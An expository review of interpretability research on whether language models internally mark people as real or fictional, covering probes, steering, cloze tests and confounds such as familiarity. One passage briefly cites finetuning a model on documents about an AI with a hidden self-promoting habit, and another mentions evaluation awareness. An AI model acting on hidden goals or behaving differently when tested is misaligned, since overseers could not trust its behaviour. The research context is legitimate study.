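# Distinguishing fictional characters from real people inside language models

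## What it means for a model to mark a person as fictional

Large language models learn to predict text from novels, news, biographies and chat, in which writers describe invented and real people in the same words. For example, the sentence "___ fell on the stairs last night, broke a wrist and is in a lot of pain" could have either kind of person as its subject. If the subject is Sherlock Holmes, nobody is in pain, and the sentence makes sense only as a story or a joke. If it is Arthur Conan Doyle, who invented Holmes, the sentence is about a real person but is false, since Doyle died in 1930. If it is "my neighbour Anna", in a user's message to a chatbot, the sentence may well be true, in which case a woman is in pain now and could need a doctor.

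*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) takes up the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's observation that proper names in novels look like references to particular individuals but are not. Models are also trained on a lot of fiction. The paper cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

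A model could nonetheless distinguish Holmes from Doyle internally, as a reader does. This report uses *reality mark* to mean any internal signal by which a model separates people who exist from people who do not. The term leaves open whether such a signal exists, what form it takes, and whether it has any effect.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list holds 2,304 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction, or vector, is a line through that space along which some property varies, for instance from gloomy text to cheerful text. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and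 colleagues, 2026), the idea that models represent properties as directions is a useful approximation that holds for many properties and fails for some.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for existence, a researcher collects the activations *h* at the names of real people and fictional characters, labels each name, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for real people and low for characters. If the probe also correctly sorts names it wasn't fitted on, the activations carry information that separates the two groups. That information could be fame, century of birth, or the words that usually appear near the name, rather than existence. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with a second one fitted to random labels. The gap in accuracy between the two, called selectivity, is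 small if the probe succeeds only because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. A probe that reads fame instead of existence can still have high selectivity, because the activations do contain information about fame.

Steering changes the model's activations. In the most common method, the researcher subtracts the average activation over many fictional characters from the average over many real people, which gives a direction *v* pointing from "character" to "real". While the model processes a sentence about Holmes, the researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets how much of *v* is added, and checks whether the reply changes.

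Both methods need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few components from a very large dictionary:

*h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one component, called a dictionary feature, and each *f* is the strength with which that feature is active. For any given token, nearly all the *f*s are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted dictionaries of up to about 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most, so a label such as "fictional character" is an interpretation. Templeton and colleagues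 test whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active (specificity) and whether turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour in a fitting way (influence on behaviour).

### Existence, familiarity, truth and frame

A probe or feature that seems to detect fictional people may be detecting a related property instead. Four properties of different things are easy to confuse: whether a person exists, whether a name is familiar, whether a statement is true, and whether a text is framed as fiction.

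Familiarity is how well a model knows a name from training, whether or not the name refers to something real. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) count a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Sherlock Holmes would count as known on any such test, while many professional athletes would not. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found also tended to mark real songs as unknown if the songs came out after the model's training. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that their detector for made-up entities, mostly places and facts, also tells obscure real entities from common ones, so a test for existence can pick up familiarity too.

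Terminology makes this worse. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, uses "fictional" for names that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, and Galeone and colleagues call theirs "fake". Neither word, used this way, fits Sherlock Holmes, who appears in thousands of pages of training data. Safer terms are *known fiction*, for characters and places that are well documented as fictional, and *invented name*, for a name made up for an experiment. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, keep the two apart. Their lists of people include Marie Curie as real, Sherlock Holmes as fictional and "Ilse Vantreave" as made-up, after a web search found nobody with that name. When a model replies that something is not widely recognised, they grade the reply as "unknown", because something obscure may still exist.

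Truth is a property of statements, so a statement about a fictional character can be true ("Conan Doyle created Sherlock Holmes") and one about a real person can be false. The truth of a sentence like "Ilse Vantreave exists" does depend on whether the person is real, and Nutter and colleagues apply truth probes to sentences of that kind. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) concerns how models represent events as probable, improbable or impossible. A broken wrist is a probable event whether the person who suffers it is real or fictional, and realist novels consist almost entirely of probable events that never happened.

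The frame is how a text presents its content, whether as a report, story, role-play, hypothetical or test. It doesn't determine whether the people in the text are real. An encyclopaedia article on Sherlock Holmes is a report about someone who never lived, and *War and Peace* is a story that includes Napoleon. A model may also register the frame without changing what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) suggests that models speaking in a persona largely keep their own representation of what is true. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it, is also a judgement about the frame. It is easy to mistake for a judgement about existence because the people in test scenarios are usually invented.

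| Case | Does the person exist? | Is the name familiar? | A statement about the person | Usual frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous character: Sherlock Holmes | No | Very | "Conan Doyle created Holmes": true | Story, but also reference works |
| Obscure real person: a parish clerk in one 1911 newspaper item | Yes, once | Barely or not at all | "He kept the parish accounts": true, though the model may have no trace of it | Report |
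| Invented name: Ilse Vantreave | No | No | "She won a Nobel Prize": false | Test |
| Real person in a novel: Napoleon in *War and Peace* | Yes, once | Very | A remark that Tolstoy made up for him: false as history | Story |
| Legendary figure: King Arthur | Disputed | Very | "He drew a sword from a stone": false, though faithful to the legend | Legend, sometimes in the form of history |
| Private person: "my neighbour Anna" | Probably; the user knows | No | "She broke her wrist": the user knows | Apparently a report |

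No two of the middle columns match in every row. Sorting by familiarity groups Holmes with Napoleon and the parish clerk with Ilse Vantreave, and each pair mixes a real person with a fictional one. A probe with two labels has to class Arthur as real or fictional, though historians have not settled whether he existed. For Napoleon, the result depends on what a reality mark attaches to. A mark on the name would class him as real, while a mark on the passage would class the whole scene as fiction, and the two could have opposite effects on a model's response to his injuries.

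### The person only the user knows

Anna is the hardest of the six. For Holmes and Doyle, a model can rely on its weights (the numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use), which associate Holmes with detective stories and Doyle with biographies. But training on public text cannot establish whether a particular user has a neighbour called Anna. The weights are no more useful for her than for Ilse Vantreave, and perhaps slightly less, because they associate "Anna" with many other Annas, including Anna Karenina.

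The model has to infer from the conversation whether Anna exists. People who write "my neighbour" usually mean a real neighbour, and a user who asks whether a swollen wrist needs an X-ray is probably asking about a real wrist. But a novelist drafting a first-person narrator would write the same words, and so would a researcher testing how the model responds to an injury. If the user then adds "this is for chapter three", Anna becomes a character, although everything already written about her stays the same.

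In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat text in a marked part of the prompt as their own knowledge. The training worked less well for events dated after the models' training data ended, because the models had no information of their own about those events and attributed the facts to the context. A model likewise has no information of its own about Anna's wrist. The parallel is loose, though, because the experiment tested general claims rather than claims about private people, and a model can attribute a fact to the user and still accept it.

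A model could mark a person as real or fictional in two ways. A stored mark comes up with the name and reflects how training texts used it. A contextual mark is worked out afresh from the conversation. Experiments with famous names can establish a stored mark, but they don't settle Anna's case. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The relevant one here is uniformity, which roughly requires one representation to do the same job across different domains. If a direction separates Holmes from Marie Curie but doesn't indicate whether a user's neighbour exists, it is better described as a record of two kinds of writing than as a mark of existence.

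### Readable, used, and relevant to treatment

Three questions about a reality mark call for increasingly strong evidence, and a positive answer to one does not carry over to the next.

A probe can show whether the difference between fictional and real people is readable from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues are firm that it can show no more than this, because activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

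A model can represent the fact that a person is fictional without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the claim that a model uses information needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the model represents it, and notes that neuroscientists had to learn the same about brains. Researchers usually test for use by changing the activations. In amnesic probing, they delete the part of the activations *h* that lies along the probe's direction *w*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, and check whether the model's behaviour deteriorates. In activation patching, they copy that part from a sentence about Doyle into the same sentence about Holmes and check whether the model begins to write about Holmes as a historical figure. A change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses the information, but the absence of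 a change proves little, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A probe can read a property from a model that hardly uses it, and this happens in practice as well as in principle. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a probe's accuracy need not track how much a task depends on the property. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that detected made-up entities perfectly but barely affected how the model handled them.

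Marking a person as fictional may not change how the model treats them. The model might use the mark only to answer quiz questions about who was real, and still respond to a broken wrist in the same way for Sherlock Holmes and for a real person. Treatment includes whether the model urges the user to get medical help, refuses to assist someone who wants to hurt the person, and protects the person's private details. Human readers feel sorry for Anna Karenina even though they know she is not real. In the literary theorist James Phelan's account, which Roland and So adopt, readers engage with characters as people pursuing their own ends while remaining aware that somebody invented them.

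Even a successful steering experiment needs careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). Suppose that pushing Anna towards "fictional" makes the model less insistent about the X-ray. The push may have made the model treat Anna as fictional, but it may equally have made the model treat the conversation as a test, or made it less sure of everything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to predict what should change and what should stay the same. For example, the advice should become less urgent while the medical facts in it remain the same.

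Any concern for people that a model learns from text comes from reading about the suffering of fictional characters as well as real people. That concern could be limited to real people only if marking someone as fictional changed how the model treated them. The same change would exclude Anna whenever the model mistook her for a character.

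## Telling famous characters, invented names and real people apart

The simplest way to test whether a model distinguishes Sherlock Holmes from Arthur Conan Doyle is to ask it. Chat models tend to give long, qualified answers that are hard to compare, so Nutter and colleagues use a cloze test, in which they write the start of the answer and measure how the model would continue it. Sutradhar and Roger ran the same test on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and published every name they used.

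### A fill-in question

The model receives the text "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional? It is", and the researchers read off the probabilities of two possible next words. The score for a name is

*p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))*

Suppose the model gives "fictional" a probability of 0.594 and "real" a probability of 0.006, and spreads the remaining 0.4 over words such as "a" and "both". Then *p* is 0.006/(0.594 + 0.006), or 0.01. Dividing by the sum leaves out the other words, so a model that is more likely to write "a fictional detective" still gets a usable score. Sutradhar and Roger average *p* over three wordings of the question, each under three system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation).

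They drew up two lists of 24 pairs. One pairs known fiction with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The other pairs invented names with real things, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average *p* of the real items minus the average *p* of the fictional ones, so a model that sorts them perfectly scores 1 and a model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.

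| List | Model | Average *p*, real items | Average *p*, fictional items | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Known fiction | Finetuned on one false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Invented names | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented names | Finetuned on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

Few of these items are people. The known fiction includes Holmes, Darth Vader and Princess Peach, paired with Doyle, the actor Alec Guinness and Princess Diana. Four of the 24 invented names belong to people: a philosopher called Anselm Thrune, a composer, a painter and an engineer. Sutradhar and Roger report only averages, but the original model's averages are extreme enough to limit what the individual scores could be. Twenty-four scores that average 0.002 add up to about 0.05, so none can be higher than 0.06, even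 allowing for rounding. The same arithmetic puts Doyle, Guinness and Diana above 0.84. Qwen3-8B therefore sorted all six correctly. Familiarity cannot explain that, since Holmes is at least as well known as Guinness. The model must have used something it had learned about Holmes and Vader specifically. This is evidence of a stored mark, although six very famous names are a small sample.

The low scores for invented names need another explanation. No training text mentions Anselm Thrune, so none describes him as fictional. The cloze has no third option such as "unknown", so the model seems to default to "fictional" for names that were not in its training text. If that is right, obscure real people should get low scores too. The lists contain nobody as obscure as a parish clerk, but the real items paired with invented names are less famous than those paired with known fiction. They include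 Emily Roebling, an engineer, and the English town of Ravenglass. Their average score is 0.946, which puts the 24 items a total of 1.3 below the maximum. The model would produce that shortfall if it classed one real item as fictional and leaned slightly that way on another.

The default for invented names is easy to disturb. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model further on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Sutradhar and Roger did this to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 documents and one false claim for each copy. The finetuned rows of the table are averages over those copies. The claims came from a bank that includes the statement that light travels slower than sound in air. Although the invented names in the test were new to the model, their average score rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Scores for known fiction changed much less. This fits the idea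 that the label "fictional" rests on stored information for known fiction such as Hogwarts, but only on a default for invented names such as the Ondari River.

However, scores for known fiction can also rise. Nutter and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. The score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and the score for the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. They reduced it by training an earlier version of the model, from before its assistant training, and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant, which gave Harry Potter a score of 25%. They suspect that the usual procedure, training the finished assistant directly, damages what assistant training had built up. If so, the model's reliability about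 Harry Potter comes partly from its assistant training and partly from what it read about him. Placing a tag at the start of every training document also cut Qwen3-14B's average score for known fiction after finetuning from 51.7% to 25.7%.

A drifted model might have changed what it represents about Harry Potter, or it might only have become more likely to answer "real". Sutradhar and Roger point out that subtracting one average from the other cancels a general preference for the word "real", but this works only if the preference moves both averages equally. Real items that already score 0.95 or 0.99 have almost no room to rise, so a general preference for "real" would look much like a loss of separation.

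A second measure, the truth probes that Nutter and colleagues apply to statements of existence, does not depend on the word the model chooses. On the original Qwen3-14B, these probes put real and made-up entities only 30 percentage points apart, compared with 87 on the cloze. After finetuning, the gap shrank to about 10 points, mostly because real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up ones rose from 45% to 50%. The cloze gap shrank because the made-up entities moved instead. Since both measures show a loss of separation, the drift is probably more than a change in the model's wording.

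### Recognising a name

The cloze explicitly prompts the model to judge whether someone exists. A user's message that someone fell on the stairs does not prompt that judgment, and the model might never determine whether the person is real unless asked. Researchers can use activations to check what the model represents when it only reads a name.

Most of this work grew out of research on hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, so it concerns names that a model does not recognise. In the study of known and unknown entities described earlier, Ferrando and colleagues found dictionary features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model cannot say much about. According to the summary in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), a model trained for chat reuses these features to decline questions about unknown entities. Tamoyan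 and colleagues also object that a model may know some facts about an entity and not others. They found that Gemma 2 2B had such partial knowledge of 1,865 out of 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. Both studies used only real players, films, cities and songs, so neither shows how a model registers a fictional character.

To compare real names with fake ones, Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real things, using 50 matched questions of each kind. They looked for the difference in six ways. Some of their results are areas under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

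| Readout | Where in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Layer 5 onwards | AUC 1.000 |
| Output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) | Layer 9 | AUC 1.000 |
| Spread of the model's five likeliest next words | Layer 25 | AUC 0.913 |
| One neuron | Layer 15 | 88% correct |
| One dictionary feature | Layer 22 | Active for 88% of fake items and no real ones |
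| Length of the name's input vector | Before the first layer | 83% correct |

The last row uses only the length of the input vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any processing. That length cannot reflect anything the model works out about Norlandia. It reflects which fragments make up the word and how common they are. If that alone sorts 83% of the items, some of the perfect scores higher in the table may be largely due to "Norlandia" looking made up. Galeone and colleagues respond with the comparison of obscure and common real entities mentioned earlier, which the same attention head separates with an AUC of 0.993. Since both groups have genuine names, this is a fair reply to the worry about spelling, but familiarity could still explain the result.

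### Why fame can pass for existence

The following example shows how a probe intended to detect real people can learn to detect fame instead. Suppose each name produces two numbers in the activations. *F* is +3 for a familiar name and −3 for an unfamiliar one. *R* is +1 for someone who exists or once existed and −1 for someone who never did. *F* has the larger magnitude because the example assumes that familiarity affects the activations more strongly than existence does.

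A researcher trains a probe on famous real people such as Marie Curie and invented names such as Ilse Vantreave. The group averages differ by 6 in *F* and 2 in *R*, so the direction between them weights *F* three times as heavily as *R*. The probe's score is therefore 3*F* + *R*, and a positive score means "real".

| | Familiar (*F* = +3) | Unfamiliar (*F* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exists or existed (*R* = +1) | Marie Curie: 9 + 1 = **+10** | Parish clerk of 1911: −9 + 1 = **−8** |
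| Never existed (*R* = −1) | Sherlock Holmes: 9 − 1 = **+8** | Ilse Vantreave: −9 − 1 = **−10** |

The probe correctly classifies every name of the kinds it was trained on, but it wrongly labels Holmes real and the parish clerk unreal, both by wide margins. The activations in this example do contain a reality mark, *R*, but the probe barely uses it. Without *R*, Curie would score +9 and Vantreave −9, and the probe would appear just as accurate. A probe can therefore perfectly separate famous people from invented names even if the model has no reality mark.

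Training the probe on Curie against Holmes would avoid the problem. The two differ only in *R*, so the direction between them does not depend on *F*, and the probe sorts all four names correctly. In a real model, it could not be expected to work in the right-hand column, because a model trained on no text about the clerk has no stored information to distinguish him from Vantreave. Any stored mark of whether someone is real therefore has to be looked for among famous names.

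Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, filled three of the four cells, mostly with people. The study tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four domains (athletes, writers, musicians and cities), it used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones, and 42 invented ones that follow the rules of Polish word formation. The footballer Robert Lewandowski is among the famous athletes, and "Roman Lewandowicz" illustrates the invented ones. For each person, the prompt was the Polish for "Who is this? Answer in one sentence", with the name filled in. Brzezinka trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to reply.

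A probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.990 to 1.000, depending on the version of Bielik. A probe for famous against obscure real athletes did as well or better, at 0.998 to 1.000, but a probe for obscure real athletes against invented ones reached only 0.819 to 0.913. So famous athletes are about as easy to tell from obscure ones as from invented ones using the model's activations, while real and invented athletes are considerably harder to tell apart when the real ones aren't famous.

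Even the fainter difference may have little to do with whether the people exist. Brzezinka suggests that the invented names may be slightly odd in ways the model detects, or that the model may partly recognize the forms of the real names. Probes can also score high by chance, given only 84 names and a free choice of layer. For probes trained on shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of scores was between 0.72 and 0.74 for famous against invented athletes. A result of 0.82 is above that range, but not far above it.

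Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no labels or fitted probe. It takes the activations *a* of the neurons in one layer, turns them into shares *pᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaⱼ²*, and adds up the squares of the shares. If *n* neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the sum is 1/*n*, so a high value means that activity is concentrated in a few neurons. This sum, or a closely related entropy, separated famous from invented athletes with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98, and obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82. The results fall in the same order as those from fitted probes.

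The signal is quite general. A probe trained on one domain and tested on another kept an average AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the same signal marks famous athletes and famous writers. Such uniformity is one of the criteria for calling an internal state a belief, but this signal tracks familiarity. A model can also recognize a person without knowing much about them. The smallest Bielik separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but when Brzezinka asked it five times about each of the 42 famous athletes, it didn't get all five answers fully right for any of them. The largest version got all five fully right for 19 athletes.

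*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up, replaced the two levels of fame with a scale. It covers 1,200 real Polish names, sorted into ten bands by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. In models with extensive Polish training, the probe's score rose with popularity (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). Two of these models were made by further training existing ones. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Only the amount of Polish training text changed, and the same names were real before and after, so a score that shifts in this way is tracking the model's exposure to names rather than whether a person is real.

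In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, by contrast, the scores separated real from invented names fairly well (AUCs of 0.871 and 0.859 for the largest versions) but hardly varied with popularity. This pattern could reflect a reality mark, since existence does not come in degrees, but it is at least as likely that the models know little about most of the Polish names, famous or not, and are responding to the form of the invented ones. A classifier that used only short runs of letters, with no language model, reached an AUC of 0.786, which is only 0.07 to 0.09 lower.

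### What comes up with an invented name

Probes show that unfamiliar names leave a trace without showing what the trace contains. Tuomi tried to find out by translating activations back into words. The method runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and multiplies the result by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores:

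*Δh = h₁ − h₂, word scores = Δh · Wᵤᵀ*

Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and the highest-scoring words indicate what the first prompt adds to the second.

One prompt for Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, read "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", and its partner was about an invented person, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859. The completions confidently credited Tesla with the Tesla coil and Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. Inside the model, the top words for Tesla included "alternating" and "electric", while those for Vogelkirche were only pieces of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". Similarly, the top words for Marie Curie included "radioactive", and those for the invented Helena Brandström included "Brand". Since Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, Tuomi repeated the comparison with an invented name of matching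 length, Halvard Kessler, against Tesla, Curie and Newton, and got the same result.

The results for mountains were similar. Phi-2 gave a definite height for both Mount Cook in New Zealand and an invented Mount Silverhorn in the same range, with almost the same confidence in its next word. The subtraction brought up words such as "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook, but only round numbers typical of mountain heights for Silverhorn.

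Tuomi found that the invented names stood out because no facts came up with them. No signal amounted to a "made up" label, but one could exist without appearing in the readout, because the method can miss information that does not line up with any particular word. The evidence is also limited to hand-picked examples in one small model. Still, the absence of facts would be enough to produce the near-perfect probes described above, though it would not identify Sherlock Holmes as fictional. Watson, Baker Street and the violin should come up with his name as readily as alternating current comes up with Tesla's, so this measure would group him with real people like Tesla and Curie.

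Phi-2 could still store the fact that Holmes is a character alongside other facts about him, such as that he plays the violin. The cloze results suggest that Qwen3-8B stores something similar. But a fact that a model can retrieve when asked is weaker than a marker that is present whenever the name appears, and only such a marker could be expected to affect how a model handles a story about a fall on the stairs.

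A probe trained on fictional and real people of equal fame would help decide between the two, but none of these studies trains one. The pairs in Sutradhar and Roger's list would be a start, although Alec Guinness is not as famous as Darth Vader. A larger set could match characters and people on page views, century and occupation, pairing fictional detectives with real ones, for example. Since words like "novel", "played by" and "sequel" often appear near characters' names, training the probe on characters from novels and testing it on characters from films or video games would show how far the result depends on one genre's vocabulary. The decisive test would use sentences that don't mention fiction, such as "Holmes broke his wrist" and "Doyle broke his wrist".

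### From recognising a name to acting on it

Recognition need not affect what a model says. Brzezinka sampled 2,520 answers from the four Bielik models about athletes, and two thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented people. The models declined to answer twice and hedged once. In every other case they stated something as fact, even when the athlete did not exist.

Galeone and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 2B to say that it did not know when asked about fake entities. Without steering, it made up an answer to about 70% of these questions. They first added a direction, computed from average activations, that separates fake from real entities perfectly, but this made the model invent more. Amplifying the dictionary feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times produced no additional refusals, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real things. Switching off the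 500 neurons that best separated fake from real had no effect.

A direction built from the model's output vocabulary worked better. It points from confident opening words such as "The" and "Paris" towards cautious ones such as "Unfortunately", and it also separates fake from real items. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused no real questions. Because this direction gave some control, the title *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* is a little too strong.

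Galeone and colleagues explain the weak effect geometrically. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the vocabulary-based detection direction and a direction that promotes refusals, the cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A push along the detection direction therefore moves the activations only 12% as far towards refusal as the same push along the refusal direction would. The researchers then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, which by the same calculation raises the figure to about 37%. On a harder set of questions, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for questions with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for questions with plausible ones, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 real questions was wrongly refused.

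It is hard to say how much of this the rotation achieved. On the harder set, Galeone and colleagues compare the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated direction. In a preliminary trial with 20 fake items, the unrotated direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotated one raised them to 90%, a difference of one item. The rotated direction also partly pushes the model towards refusing in general, so its success does not show that the model had begun to act on its own recognition of the name. The angle does not predict behaviour either. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has nearly the same geometry, with a cosine of 0.20, but it refuses questions about fake entities every time without steering.

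Steering worked much better in Brzezinka's follow-up study, which used people. Of the four large models tested there, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. It declined between 52% and 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% of the time for cities. Results about invented capitals may therefore understate how much an unfamiliar name matters when it belongs to a person.

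The steering direction ran from the average activation for unfamiliar athletes to the average for well-known ones. Without steering, Gemma 4 12B declined to describe 24% of the well-known athletes. Steering strongly towards "unfamiliar" raised that to 100%. Steering the other way reduced refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them instead. Steering by the same amount in random directions garbled the text but never caused a refusal. The direction's cosine with a separately measured refusal direction was −0.14, so it was not simply a refusal direction. The experiment covers one model and 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

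The experiment shows that familiarity can control whether a model describes a person or declines to. It does not show that existence can, because the "unfamiliar" group mixed obscure real athletes with invented ones. Before any steering, the model declined to describe 81% of the obscure real athletes and 64% of the invented ones. With 42 names in each group, that difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that the model was more likely to describe real people. The same steering then removed the refusals for both groups.

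## Probes on statements: fictional claims, impossible events and role-play

Names usually appear in sentences about what someone did or what happened to them, and another family of probes works on whole sentences of this kind. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) supplied the standard lists of simple, unambiguous true and false statements, and found that larger models have a linear representation of truth that carries over between topics. It also warned that earlier truth probes may have picked up some other property that correlated with truth in their training data. Fiction is a useful check on this because a sentence about Sherlock Holmes can be correct according to the stories although nothing in the world makes it true. How a probe classifies such a sentence gives a clue to what the probe detects.

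### Claims that are neither true nor false

In the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, the undersea city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The city doesn't exist, so no fact about the real Pacific makes the sentence "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" true. *About the Unreal* (2025) treats "Superman is strong" in the same way, as a claim that has to be read relative to a fictional context. On this account, all that is true in the actual world is that certain publications describe the character as strong. Calling the Bikini Bottom sentence false also causes a problem, because its negation, "Bikini Bottom is not in the Pacific Ocean", should then be true, and a viewer would reject that too.

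Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give fictional claims a third label, "neither", alongside true and false. They give the same label to sentences built from invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A probe with only two outcomes has to class all these sentences as true or false, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such probes often do so confidently. A high truth score for "Holmes lodged in Baker Street" is therefore weak evidence that a model treats Holmes as a real person.

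Dies and colleagues studied 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using claims about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. The fictional claims come from lists of fictional settlements, diseases and medicines, and from invented vocabularies such as Roald Dahl's ("Snozzberry is a type of berry"). For the synthetic claims, a program assembled new names that imitate the letter patterns of either real or fictional names. The researchers then used databases and web searches to remove names that already existed.

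They also checked that the fictional names were more familiar to the models than the synthetic ones, using the probability that a model gives to the key names in each sentence. For Llama 3.3 70B and the city claims, this probability averaged 0.248 in true sentences, 0.240 in false ones, 0.182 in fictional ones and 0.021 in synthetic ones. True and false sentences score almost the same, so the measure reflects how familiar the names are and depends little on whether the claim is correct.

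### Counting fiction as true

The experiment measures how much a model's sorting of ordinary truths suffers when fiction counts as true. Dies and colleagues first fit a probe with the true statements on one side and everything else on the other. They then move the fictional statements to the "true" side, fit the probe again, and run both probes on true statements that neither has seen. A retraction is a true statement that the original probe classed as true and the refitted probe does not:

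*retraction rate = retractions / true statements that the original probe classed as true*

Suppose there are 100 unseen true statements, including "The city of Surat is located in India", and the original probe classifies 80 of them as true. If the refitted probe still classifies 76 of those 80 as true, the retraction rate is 4/80, or 5%. The refitted probe may also classify as true some of the 20 that the original missed, but the researchers count those separately.

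The model doesn't change between the two fits, so the activations for the sentence about Surat stay the same and only the probe's boundary moves. In this version of the experiment, retractions measure how easily one boundary can put fictional claims and ordinary truths on the same side, although Dies and colleagues describe them as withdrawn beliefs.

A second version of the experiment questions the model directly instead of using a probe. The researchers place 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a question about a true statement, and the model answers true, false or neither. Here the added text can change what the model does, and the effects are much larger. For cities, the median model rejected 27% of the truths it had previously accepted once it had read fictional statements, compared with 51% or 53% for synthetic ones, depending on which names they imitated. For word meanings,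 the figures were 34% for fictional statements and 49% or 67% for synthetic ones.

Some of the fictional statements in that comparison contradict their own source, because the data include a negated form of every claim. When the researchers used only statements that are correct within the fiction, the rates fell to 17% for cities and 29% for words. Accurate, familiar fiction therefore affected the models least. A plausible reason is that models already associate Bikini Bottom with a cartoon but have no such association for Norminsk, so statements about Bikini Bottom imply little about a real city such as Surat.

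Some of the apparent loss of belief could also come from the model interpreting the conversation differently. A hundred sentences about places nobody has heard of are a strong hint that the conversation is a puzzle or a test, and "neither true nor false" would be a sensible answer to every one of them. If a model kept giving that answer when it reached Surat, the study would record a retraction, because it counts "neither" together with "false".

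The probe results are less tidy. The following percentages pool the study's counts over all 21 models.

| Statements moved to the "true" side | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, imitating real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, imitating fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Random numbers in place of activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

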